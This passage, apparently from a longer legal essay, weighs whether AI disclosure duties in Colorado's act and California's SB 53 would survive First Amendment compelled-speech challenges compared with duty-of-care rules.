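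Legislators may also be overestimating how well disclosure duties will hold up in court. A duty of care mainly regulates what a company does, and courts usually review such rules leniently. xAI could challenge Colorado's act as a speech law only by arguing that building a model is speech, a question no court decided in that case. A disclosure duty, however, directly compels speech. If the Supreme Court takes the drug case and narrows what states may require, Colorado's refusal letters would probably survive because they state facts about a company's own decision. California's summaries of catastrophic risk would be more vulnerable, and SB 53 has no general duty of care that would remain if courts struck them down.
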